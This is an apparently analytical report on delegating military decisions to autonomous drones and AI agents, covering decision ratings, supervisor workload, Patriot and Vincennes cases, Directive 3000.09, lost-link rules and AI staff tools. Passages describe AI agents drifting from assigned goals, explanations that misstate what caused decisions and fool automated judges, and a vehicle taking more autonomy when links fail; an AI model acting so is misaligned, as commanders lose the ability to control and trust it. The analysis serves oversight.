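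Both verdicts on risk seem too generous. According to Viher, Bunker reasoned that accepting a risk can result from calculating possible outcomes. A computer can estimate that a route carries a one-in-ten chance of losing the vehicle, but accepting that chance means being willing to answer for the loss, and in the story it is the commander who compares the routes and chooses.

Machines also differ from subordinates in a way that neither list of principles covers. Twelve lieutenants will misjudge an unfamiliar vehicle in different ways, and some will get it right, but twelve drones running the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same time. An enemy who finds a pattern of paint or heat that fools one of them has probably fooled them all. One drone's record of good decisions therefore gives less reassurance about the other eleven than it seems to if all of them are about to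 meet something new.

Michael, writing in the same month as Bunker, concluded that the principles of mission command suit autonomous weapons well. The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Bunker asked whether a machine could take a subordinate's place, while Michael was more concerned with how commanders should use such weapons. Michael valued the principles because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker. An officer can accept both positions by using mission command to direct the people who operate the machines and treating the machines themselves as equipment with stated limits on its behaviour.

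### Rating decisions one at a time

A single drone flight involves dozens of decisions, and a commander may want to delegate most of them and keep two. Whether the drone can "show initiative" is therefore too broad a question to settle before a mission. The commander can start by listing the decisions: where to fly, where to point the camera, how to classify an object, when to report it, whether to follow it, and whether to attack.

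He then rates each decision on four counts. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action before it does damage. Time available runs from the moment the machine is ready to act until the opportunity or danger has passed. Ambiguity is how much competent people would disagree about the right answer if they saw the same sensor data. Harm is the worst plausible result of acting wrongly or of wrongly doing nothing.

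The ratings lead to one of three arrangements. *Approval* keeps a person in the loop. *Veto* applies command by negation to the machine, which announces what it intends to do and proceeds unless a person objects. Under *free action within limits*, the machine acts and reports afterwards, if at all. Decisions that are harmless and easily reversed can be left to free action. Anything irreversible and harmful needs approval if there is time for it. If there is not, a veto may be enough, but only if a person has time to notice the announcement, understand it and get a reply back to the machine. If a veto is also impossible, the commander should allow free action only when ambiguity is low and doing nothing would probably do more harm than a mistake. Otherwise he should forbid the action, even if that means missing the target.

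Applied to the drone platoon, the ratings might look like this.

| Decision | Reversible? | Time | Ambiguity | Harm if wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change course inside the search area** | Yes | Seconds | Low | One aircraft | Free action |
| **Leave the search area to follow a vehicle** | Mostly | A minute or two | Medium | A gap in coverage, or a collision with friendly shellfire | Veto |
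| **Report a vehicle as a launcher** | Until somebody acts on it | Seconds | High | Depends on who acts | Free action, with the image attached |
| **Shoot down a drone diving at the platoon** | No | Seconds | Low | Soldiers' lives either way | Free action inside a small area |
| **Attack a launcher in open country** | No | Minutes | Medium | Deaths of friendly troops or civilians | Approval |
| **Attack a launcher beside a village** | No | Minutes | High | Many civilian deaths | Approval, and no attack if the link fails |

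A tired supervisor or a dead headset battery can leave a machine without an answer, just as jamming can. The silence stops an attack that needs approval but lets one that is only subject to a veto go ahead. This is a strong reason to use a veto only for actions the commander could accept if nobody were watching.

The row about reporting shows a weakness in the method. Labelling a vehicle a launcher does no harm if a person still studies the image before anyone fires. But if another program uses the report to pick a weapon and presents the lieutenant with a single button, the label largely determines the decision to attack. A planner who rates each step separately can find every step harmless and miss this, so he also has to ask how each step's output will be used.

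### Command by negation at sea

Navies have the longest experience with the veto. In the U.S. Navy, an admiral commanding a group of ships delegates tasks such as air defence to a subordinate commander. That officer acts on his own judgement, keeps the admiral informed, and treats the admiral's silence as consent. The practice arose because air attacks develop faster than one person can direct the defence of a dozen ships.

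A ship's crew can apply the same idea to a machine. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second will hit 90 seconds after it rises over the radar horizon 27 kilometres away. The Aegis combat system on American destroyers lets the crew set engagement rules in advance, based on factors such as a contact's speed, height and heading. In its most automatic setting, the system fires at contacts that match the rules unless the crew orders it to hold fire. The captain and officers make most of the decisions hours earlier, when they choose the rules and judge whether the threat justifies switching them on.

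On these ratings, the arrangement suits ships because a missile in flight looks unlike most other things on a radar, the open sea holds few civilians, and hesitation can mean losing the ship. It is less suitable for a cruiser in a busy strait with an airliner climbing overhead. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. People made that decision, and members of the crew had reported the aircraft as descending although the ship's system recorded it as climbing. The value of human approval therefore depends on how well people understand the situation, just as the value of a preset rule depends on how well it fits the surroundings.

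### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found a chain of small failures. The Patriot system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target, and fired. Their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

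The crew had the authority to refuse, but they had only a label, a minute to decide and no second source of information, so their approval added almost nothing to the software's conclusion. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. This would make sense under a barrage of missiles, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, even a tiny rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody.

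According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed possible causes of failure that included human error, breakdowns between people and machines, and degraded communications. The Tornado case had all three. The crew's decision would have rated very badly for ambiguity, and a commander who had seen that rating could have required a second source or a different rule for contacts descending along a friendly return route.

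### One supervisor, twelve drones

The Patriot crew had one contact to judge, but a supervisor of many machines also has to find time to judge each one. The figures below are illustrative.

The platoon flies 12 drones, and each raises 15 decisions an hour, for a total of 180. A proper review takes 45 seconds, so one supervisor working without a break can review 80 decisions an hour. If every decision needs a review, 100 an hour will not get one. The supervisor could oversee only five drones, which would raise 75 decisions an hour. The platoon could use three supervisors, since 180 reviews take two and a quarter hours. Or the commander could delegate some of the decisions to the aircraft.

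Another solution, a dishonest one, is to review all 180 in 20 seconds each. The records would then show a human approving every decision. An overloaded supervisor tends to end up doing this without anyone choosing it.

Five drones is in fact too many if the answers are urgent. Requests do not arrive at neat intervals, and a supervisor who is nearly always busy builds up a queue. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

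*wait* = 45*ρ* / 2(1 − *ρ*) seconds,

where *ρ* is the fraction of the time that the supervisor is busy. With five drones *ρ* is 75/80, or about 0.94, and the average wait is more than five and a half minutes. With four drones *ρ* is 0.75, and the wait falls to 68 seconds. The launcher will move within a few minutes, so the fifth drone makes the other four much less useful.

Delegation reduces the supervisor's workload. Suppose that each drone makes 15 decisions an hour. It acts freely on ten, which concern flying and searching, notifies the supervisor of three so that she can veto them, and needs her approval for two. With 12 drones, she has 24 approvals an hour, which take 18 minutes, and 36 notices, which take another 12 minutes if she reads each for 20 seconds. Supervising all 12 drones then takes only half of her time. The time spent on notices must be counted because, if she has no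 time to read them, the drones are in effect acting freely on those decisions too.

She needs the spare half hour for times when requests arrive together. If all 12 drones find the same convoy and request approval at once, the last will wait nine minutes for an answer. This can happen however low her average workload is, so she needs a rule for which request to take first, and every request needs an expiry time after which the aircraft abandons it.

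Another way to save attention is to involve a supervisor only when something crosses a limit. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) tested a version of this in simulated driving. A learning program chose whether a human or an automated driver had control, and reconsidered only when the car broke a constraint such as speed or distance from other vehicles. In some cases the team did far better than its best member alone. But this kind of supervision works only if the machine can tell when a limit has been crossed, which is harder when the limit concerns the chance that a truck is an ambulance than when it concerns the distance to the car in front.

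### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy leaves much of this choice to commanders. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 version. Its central rule is that such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael complained that the earlier version never defined "appropriate" and that enemy jamming made the meaning even less clear. The phrase covers a person who approves each shot and can also cover one who set the limits the day before.

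Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Developers must test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attack. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the people who authorise or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

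The Directive regulates fully autonomous weapons without banning them, and it does not require a human in the loop. Pentagon officials have described it differently. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. The statement about responsibility is consistent with the policy, but the claim that a human has always been in the loop is not.

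Targeting doctrine has moved further from the officials' description. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, reports that a revision approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It adds that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". In the terms used above, this would move some targeting decisions from approval to veto, and perhaps to free action. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That may be true of present practice without contradicting the doctrine's forecast.

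The Directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted its aim as removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would protect American troops and allies if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* on 24 July, and the 90 days ended on 3 September. The requirements described here come from the 2023 text, which a reissued directive would replace. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves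 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Critics disagree about what the revision should fix. Just Security calls for tighter definitions, because officials and commentators confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system. This would address the problem of the drone's label, where no single program "selects and engages" but the programs together leave a person little to decide. It would also bring much ordinary staff software under weapons review, which would be hard to reconcile with the memorandum's emphasis on speed.

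### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) records. They have not agreed on a definition or a binding rule. The expert group drafting the text works by consensus, so a few states can block a text that most others support. The group's mandate runs until the treaty's review conference in late 2026.

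Much of the argument is over wording. In September 2025, 42 states jointly endorsed "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Australia did not join them. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility, while British rules call for appropriate human oversight. Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from both sides.

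The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer rules that would require effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would rule out a drone that hunts soldiers, however carefully a commander had set its limits, but would not affect a ship's defence against missiles. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban.

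### Human control or human command

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They define control as overseeing a system closely enough to understand what it is doing and intervene. Under command, a person sets the intent and the limits, and the machine acts within them without constant supervision.

Advocates of delegating decisions to machines give three main reasons against constant human supervision. First, it needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam or attack. Second, it slows the machine to human speed and so wastes the advantage of having it. If a person must review everything, either the drones sit idle or the reviews become a sham. Third, armed forces already assign responsibility through command, and nobody expects a general to watch every rifleman.

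The term comes from the philosopher S. Kate Devitt, who proposed a way of putting it into practice in a 2023 chapter on "advance control directives". These are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients decide while well what doctors should do if they can no longer choose. Commanders would likewise decide beforehand what a machine may do, with lawyers and engineers present. They would rehearse in simulation, with fast events slowed down and slow ones sped up until a person could follow them. This would give them time to think carefully, which they lack in combat. The comparison is imperfect because a commander, unlike a patient, is deciding what will happen to other people, and an enemy will be trying to make the situation differ from the one the commander planned for.

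Critics object that human command leaves nobody who can prevent a wrongful attack or fairly answer for it. Suppose a lieutenant sends out a drone with permission to attack launchers in a valley, the link fails, and the drone hits an ambulance. She has done her job as human command defines it, but she could not have stopped the attack.

The critics are partly right about prevention. Forces that adopt human command give up the chance that someone will see the red cross on the roof at the last moment. How much this matters depends on the decision. The Patriot crew formally had that chance but could make little use of it, so a better rule written in advance would have protected the Tornado more than the crew's control over firing did. When there are minutes to decide and the situation is unclear, as with a launcher beside a village, a person can often catch the error, and giving up that chance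 would be reckless. Human command is a reasonable standard for decisions that the ratings would assign to free action anyway. Hepworth and colleagues want it for all AI-enabled military systems, but their evidence does not support applying it that broadly.

They reply that a chain of responsibility for the attack always exists, because people always decide to build, approve and launch a weapon. But showing that people took part does not show that any of them deserves blame. Devitt's own conditions are stricter, holding a person morally responsible only if she was free to choose, knew enough, was capable of deciding and could reasonably have foreseen the result. If the drone's behaviour was unpredictable, the lieutenant does not meet the last condition, and punishing her would make her a scapegoat.

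Hepworth and colleagues place accountability at the level of the whole unit, which no court can try, and let one machine divide its mission and delegate parts of it to other machines. Both choices make it harder to hold a person responsible. If a third drone makes a mistake under limits that a second drone passed on, investigators may struggle to find any person who chose those limits. A commander could avoid this by forbidding machines to pass on any authority that a named officer has not approved for delegation.

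The legal doctrine of command responsibility offers a partial model. It makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes that lawyers use this doctrine to define human control. One advantage is that liability depends partly on what the commander could have known. But the doctrine fits machines awkwardly because it requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a launcher has not committed one.

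Who should answer for the attack depends on the facts. If tests had shown that the drone sometimes mistook ambulances for launchers, and the lieutenant knew this and sent it over the road leading to the field hospital, she should answer for it. If nobody had told her about the results, or nobody had tested the drone against ambulances, the officers who cleared it for use should. If everyone had worked carefully and the drone failed in a way none of them could have foreseen, the brigade commander still answers to his superior for what his brigade did, but a criminal court would probably convict no one.

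## Writing orders and limits for autonomous systems

Once the brigade commander has decided what his drones may do alone, somebody has to put that decision into a form their software can use. The lieutenant can work out what a four-sentence order leaves unsaid, but a drone has only what its designers and operators have given it.

### From intent to rules

Suppose a platoon must look for air-defence launchers before helicopters cross a valley at 06:30. The commander's order gives a purpose, a task, an end state, constraints and the risk he will accept. Software can check a rule that names something the machine can measure, a threshold, and an action to take when the measurement crosses it. A drone can check "Turn back at the ridge" by comparing its position with a line on a map, but it cannot check "Be careful near the ridge" because that rule gives no threshold or specific action.

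Constraints are the easiest part of an order to convert into machine instructions, especially limits on area, height and time. Limits on targets are harder because the system has to recognise the target. Devitt gives the example of a ground vehicle whose software identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. That figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, and cardboard cut-outs of wheels might produce the same score. It is easy to check whether a system followed the rule "report at 90 per cent confidence", but following the rule does not guarantee that a truck is there.

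How well a task can be translated into instructions for a machine depends largely on how well the machine can recognise the objects the task names. An end state can be translated only if sensors can observe it. For example, "I know which routes are safe" has to become something like "cameras have covered 90 per cent of each route in the past half hour", which is a weaker claim.

Acceptable risk can be only partly converted into instructions for software. The commander can allow the loss of two drones, and software can apply that limit. But the lieutenant understands that the limit depends on what a loss would achieve. She might risk a third drone to confirm a launcher just before the helicopters arrive, but not to photograph an empty field at dawn. Designers could write a formula for this judgment, but someone would then have to decide before take-off how many drones to risk to protect a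 helicopter crew.

The purpose is the hardest part of an order to convert into instructions for an autonomous system. Commanders include it for situations that the rest of the order no longer fits, and nobody can list those situations in advance. A planner can use the purpose to rank tasks for drones, but the ranking covers only the tasks the planner has thought of.

Researchers are trying to narrow this gap. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a command language for swarms modelled on the Aboriginal language Jingulu, and Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary of roles, effects and constraints that people and machines can share. Both make orders less ambiguous but don't supply the context that the lieutenant brings. Systems built on language models accept orders in ordinary words, so no officer has to convert them by hand. The model still has to interpret the orders, however, and the commander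 may not see how it does this.

### The mission envelope

Richard and colleagues suggest setting a mission envelope with a method borrowed from the makers of automated cars, who declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for and then test it against that declaration. They warn that military operations are harder to describe in advance and that an enemy will interfere. An enemy may, for example, make a battlefield look like one the machine has been cleared for.

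The limits also need to be enforced. One method places a separate program between the AI model and the controls to block any command that breaks a written rule. Another, which Richard and colleagues call a behavioural contract, guarantees only a minimum probability that the system will comply. If a platoon's six drones each fly twice a day and keep to a limit on 99 per cent of flights, the platoon should expect a breach about every eight days. That rate may be tolerable for a preferred altitude, but keeping drones from crossing an international border requires the blocking program.

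Such a program enforces only what somebody has defined precisely. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, software that manages forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and reassigning the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A rule that lets the software "reassign units" permits both. The software can use any authority its tools give it, so the most reliable limit is often to take a tool away. A drone whose software has no connection to a weapon cannot fire one, however it interprets its orders.

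### When the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is the part of the envelope that applies when operators can no longer correct the other parts. Its author first has to define a lost link. If ten seconds of silence counts, drones will abandon their task whenever they pass behind a hill. If the threshold is five minutes, a drone may fly several kilometres unsupervised before the behaviour begins. The link can also fail in only one direction, so that the drone receives orders but its operators hear nothing back.

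| Behaviour | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | Saves the aircraft and its stored images. Other units know where it will fly. | An enemy can end the mission by jamming and may follow the aircraft to its operators. Jamming may also disrupt the satellite navigation it needs to get home. |
| **Wait** | Gives the link time to recover and keeps the aircraft near its task. | Uses up the battery. A circling aircraft is easy to shoot down, and the jamming may not stop. |
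| **Continue** | Jamming achieves little. | Nobody can tell the aircraft about a ceasefire, a change of plan or friendly troops in its path. |
| **Continue with reduced authority** | Preserves the less dangerous part of the mission. | Designers have more behaviours to write and test. An enemy can still prevent an attack by jamming. |

Reduced authority suits reconnaissance best, because a drone can keep taking photographs with little risk to anyone. For an armed drone near a village, returning or waiting is safer. Planners can also combine these behaviours. For example, a drone could wait for two minutes, then continue searching without following vehicles, and leave at a fixed time. It should fly to a rally point away from its operators, in case the enemy is following it.

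Advocates of letting armed drones continue their missions after losing contact can argue that both sides in a modern war jam communications constantly, so a drone that needs a link to attack may never attack at all. This is a good argument for deciding before launch whether the drone may attack without a link, and within what limits. Losing contact should never give the drone more authority than it was given before launch.

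### A reconnaissance order in full

The table converts the order for the valley into instructions for six unarmed drones. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | What the commander tells the lieutenant | What the drones receive | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Helicopters cross at 06:30 and must not meet air defences. | Search the three flight lanes before anything else. | The reason the lanes matter |
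| **Task** | Find any launchers between the river and the ridge by 06:00. | From 04:30, photograph every 500-metre square at least twice. Send the image and position of any vehicle rated 60 per cent or more likely to be a launcher. | Launchers hidden in barns or under nets |
| **End state** | I know which lanes are safe. | Mark a lane "clear" if cameras have covered 90 per cent of it in the past 30 minutes and found no launcher. | The difference between "safe" and "nothing recognised" |
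| **Constraints** | Stay on this side of the ridge, and don't give away the crossing. | Turn back 300 metres before the ridge. Never put more than two drones over one lane. | Other ways of giving away the crossing |
| **Acceptable risk** | You can lose two aircraft. | After the second loss, stay two kilometres away from both crash sites. | Whether a third loss would be worthwhile |
| **Lost link** | Nothing, because she can work it out. | After 60 seconds, keep searching and store the images, but do not follow vehicles. At 05:45, fly to the rally point and transmit from there. | Any change of plan after the link fails |
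| **Expiry** | Nothing, because she will know when the crossing is over. | At 06:45, all permissions end except flying to the rally point and landing. | A delay to the crossing that nobody can report to the drones |

At 05:20 a drone photographs four men carrying long tubes onto the roof of a farmhouse under the middle lane. The tubes are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The planner was thinking of vehicles, so the software does not rate the men. The drone sends no report, finishes searching its squares and marks the lane clear. It has followed every rule, and the helicopters fly over the farmhouse. A lieutenant seeing the same images would have called headquarters at once, because she would have known what the search was for.

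The planner can add men with tubes to the list, but this will not help if the next threat is a cable strung across the valley. He could also replace "clear" with "no launcher vehicles seen", so that the pilots do not assume other threats have been ruled out. He could have the drones send a few images an hour of anything unlike the examples used in planning, although somebody would need time to look at them. Apart from these fixes, he can either foresee more situations before launch or give the machine the purpose and let it work out what matters. Devitt develops a method for foreseeing more situations.

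### Advance control directives

An advance control directive governs an autonomous system during a stated period when people cannot reach it or intervene. Devitt's process, adapted from the historian Martin van Creveld's list of the functions of command, runs roughly as follows.

1. Staff gather what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather. The system will later compare its sensor readings with this baseline.
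2. Engineers build a simulation of the battlefield that includes the system.
3. The commander works through scenarios in it with lawyers and experts in simulation, decision-making, the technology and military operations. For each scenario they decide what the system may do and what conditions trigger each action.
4. They transmit the resulting orders to the system in simulation and check that it has received and interpreted them correctly.
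5. The commander signs the directive. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should know its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
6. The system carries out only the actions that the directive authorises and keeps a record, which the commander receives once contact resumes. The team uses the results to prepare the next directive.

The document describes the machine, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It sets out the legal obligations and the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divides responsibility for the machine's functions between the manufacturer and the commander. It also covers safety, recovery of damaged machines and record-keeping. Devitt wants planners to consider inaction too. An autonomous vessel might pass a stranded boat full of people, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should help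 them and reveal its position.

Her list includes no expiry clause. The directive covers a stated period and presumably lapses when it ends, but she does not say what a machine should do if it is still out of contact then. A commander would need to add that instruction, along with events that end the directive early, such as new rules of engagement or a software update. An update matters because the team rehearsed with the old version. Richard and colleagues propose expiry conditions and a named owner for the uncertainty that remains after an AI agent's tests, and a directive based on simulations also needs both.

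The directive is meant to preserve responsibility by moving the decision to a time when the commander can understand it. Devitt borrows the medical idea of informed consent, under which a signature means little if the signer received partial or misleading information. If engineers hid a known fault, the commander's signature should not make him morally responsible for it. The directive also gives investigators a written record to compare with the machine's actions, an advantage over settings that an operator chose on a screen and nobody wrote down.

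Devitt acknowledges that medical experience is less encouraging. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for. This is plausible for some of her examples, such as robots searching for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but less so for armed drones over a valley full of people. A patient's directive also usually goes to a relative or doctor who can interpret it when circumstances change, while a drone out of contact has nobody to interpret its orders. Australia, which Devitt uses as a case study, had not adopted the idea when she wrote.

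### The casualty-evacuation vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues prefer to give the machine the purpose. In their fictional story of the driverless ambulance, the commander's spoken order includes the 5 per cent limit on detours. He also tells the vehicle to take the partly covered route, put concealment ahead of speed, and report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. The vehicle confirms the route and the main constraints to him before leaving.

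The track is drier than expected, and the vehicle raises dust that could reveal its position. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, and reports the change to the commander, who agrees. This is a good example of bounded initiative because the commander had not mentioned dust, but his orders specified which of two goals mattered more, and the delay stayed within the limit.

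The later detour around the fallen tree added 7 per cent, which exceeded the 5 per cent limit. If the planned journey took 40 minutes (the story gives no figure), the limit was two minutes and the detour took 2 minutes 48 seconds. Few people would object to an extra 48 seconds, but the wording of the order is a bigger problem. The commander told the vehicle to notify him, not to wait for permission, although Hepworth and colleagues treat 5 per cent as the limit of its authority. His limit covered only departures from the route, so the time lost to dust may not count towards it, even though the two delays together add 9 or 10 per cent.

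He also didn't say what the vehicle should do if a message failed. It fell back on a fail-safe mode that gave it more autonomy, so its designers had made the decision long before the battle. The commander could have kept that decision himself by adding one sentence: "If you can't reach me, take any covered detour that adds no more than 15 per cent, and otherwise go back to where you last had a signal."

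### Initiative or insubordination

Giving a machine the purpose of a mission makes its mistakes harder to recognise. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that coordinates a campaign across strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and reorders priorities unprompted as the situation changes. It can issue the same orders whether it is responding to new intelligence, as its owners want, or has misinterpreted the commander's intent.

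Suppose the commander's intent is to protect the army's river crossing, and the system moves six drones from the north bridge to the south bridge. It may be responding to a new report of enemy tanks on the southern road. Or it may have taken "the crossing" to mean whichever bridge carries more traffic, when the commander meant the north bridge, which his reserves will need tomorrow. The drones' movement looks the same in both cases. Lower headquarters also change their own plans in response, so a misreading at the top can spread before anyone questions it.

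A commander faces the same problem when a lieutenant leaves her assigned position, but he can ask her why and judge her answer by what he knows of her. He can also ask an AI agent, but its explanation may not describe what caused the decision. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which automated judges assessed agents from records of their reasoning and actions. Altering the reasoning but not the actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents gradually strayed from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure, and they find no agreed test for distinguishing such drift from acceptable adaptation. Their campaign system is a hypothetical example of how the confusion could arise and provides no evidence of how often it would.

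People can check from outside whether a drone has obeyed a limit, such as not crossing a ridge, but they cannot check its interpretation of the commander's intent in the same way. A commander should therefore write a limit for any departure he could not tolerate, and leave to intent only matters where he could accept a misreading. In the bridge example, he could forbid the system to leave the north bridge unwatched. He could also require it to name the new report that prompted each change of priority, so that a staff officer can check whether the report exists and supports the change. Testing is needed to find out whether the limits hold in practice.

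### Scout AI's demonstration

In February 2026 the American start-up Scout AI released a video, filmed in central California, of an order passing through several AI models to a live strike (Scout AI, 2026). In the video, the company's Fury Orchestrator software turns a commander's objective into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. The company says it used real hardware, without scripted control or manual operation.

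Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) received the order, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the software that drove the vehicle and flew the drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge, with no human intervention during the strike.

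Almost all of this information comes from Scout AI. NextGen Defense based its account on company footage, and New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* also presents the company's video. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says in the NextGen Defense article that the system "keeps the human at the center". A person gave the order, but the drone needed no further human approval to attack, so the human was at most "on the loop", in the usual terminology.

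The demonstration shows that current models can turn a short order into coordinated movement by several machines, but one filmed success does not establish how often the system fails, whether it can distinguish the truck from an ambulance, or what it does when an enemy jams its links. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. The company expected to need at least another year of development, according to Jacobs. Collin Otis, its technology chief, said the company had built Fury to follow set rules of engagement, but destroying a permitted target does not test whether Fury would refuse to attack a forbidden one.

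Passing an order between models also creates more chances to lose part of it. If a commander forbids attacks north of a road, the large model might leave that out when it summarises the task for a drone. The smaller model could follow its instructions and still attack north of the road. Richard and colleagues recommend structured handovers that record who gave authority to whom, which would help investigators find where the limit disappeared. To prevent the attack, the commander's staff should load the boundary as coordinates into the program that controls each drone's weapon, so that no model has to pass it on.

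## Keeping decisions with the commander when AI does staff work

A control program can keep a drone south of a road, but there is no comparable limit on the software that briefs a commander. Decision-support systems gather information or propose options while a person formally decides. Suppose the brigade commander has kept the right to approve every attack on a launcher. If a program picks the reports he reads, compares the weapons and puts one choice at the top of his screen, he still gives every order, but he chooses from a short list that the program made. He has lost part of the decision without delegating it, and he may not know this has happened.

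Human staffs have always filtered what reaches the commander. An officer who briefs three options has dropped others, but the commander knows her and can ask what she left out and why. An AI agent may have dropped thousands of items in a few seconds, and every headquarters that runs the same agent will tend to miss the same things. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that power increasingly comes from the ability to structure choices. She therefore wants people to influence a decision as it takes shape, instead of exercising all their authority at a single point. She offers no measurements, but following one target through a headquarters shows why an approval at the end may come too late.

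### One launcher, from sensor to approval

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the U.S. military's main targeting platform. In public demonstrations described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video. The user selects a target, compares the available weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same interface. In the war with Iran, Maven also generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

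Suppose the brigade has a similar system, with AI agents added to direct the search. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | What the software does | What the commander loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | Sends the free drones to the river road, where launchers appeared last week | Any launcher in the forest |
| **Detection** | Boxes 60 of the 900 vehicles it sees, those above a confidence threshold | Launchers under nets, which score low |
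| **Matching** | Links one box to a two-year-old record of a launcher site | The chance to ask what stands there now |
| **Ranking** | Sorts the 60 by importance and shows ten | Fifty vehicles, unless he scrolls down |
| **Options** | Shows the three fastest ways to attack | Waiting, or sending a patrol to look |
| **Presentation** | Marks one option "recommended" and starts a countdown | A neutral comparison, and some of his patience |
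| **Approval** | Waits for his answer | Nothing, but he can choose only from what remains |

The commander can refuse all three options, but he is much less likely to ask about a launcher in the forest that nobody has mentioned. Errors in collection and matching are the hardest to catch because they leave nothing on the screen to question. A bad ranking is visible to anyone who reads the whole list. The columns used to compare the options also affect his choice. Time, distance and fuel all measure how easily the brigade can strike. If no column shows how recently a person checked the target, he will tend to choose by speed.

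Good judgement at the last step cannot recover options lost at earlier steps. Suppose that each of the first five steps keeps the best course of action nine times out of ten, and that the errors are independent. The best course then reaches the commander's screen about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). A commander who always picks the best option he is shown will still miss the best one available in about two cases out of five. An officer who controls only the last step therefore controls much less than the whole decision. This is not an argument against the software, because a human staff loses options at the same steps and may lose more of them.

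### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a program that would put AI agents into most of these steps. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The network builds on Palantir's command software and on technology from Lumbra, a smaller company, for coordinating agents. The network's scope is wider than targeting. The department's January 2026 AI strategy covered agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution", according to Holland & Knight's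 *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

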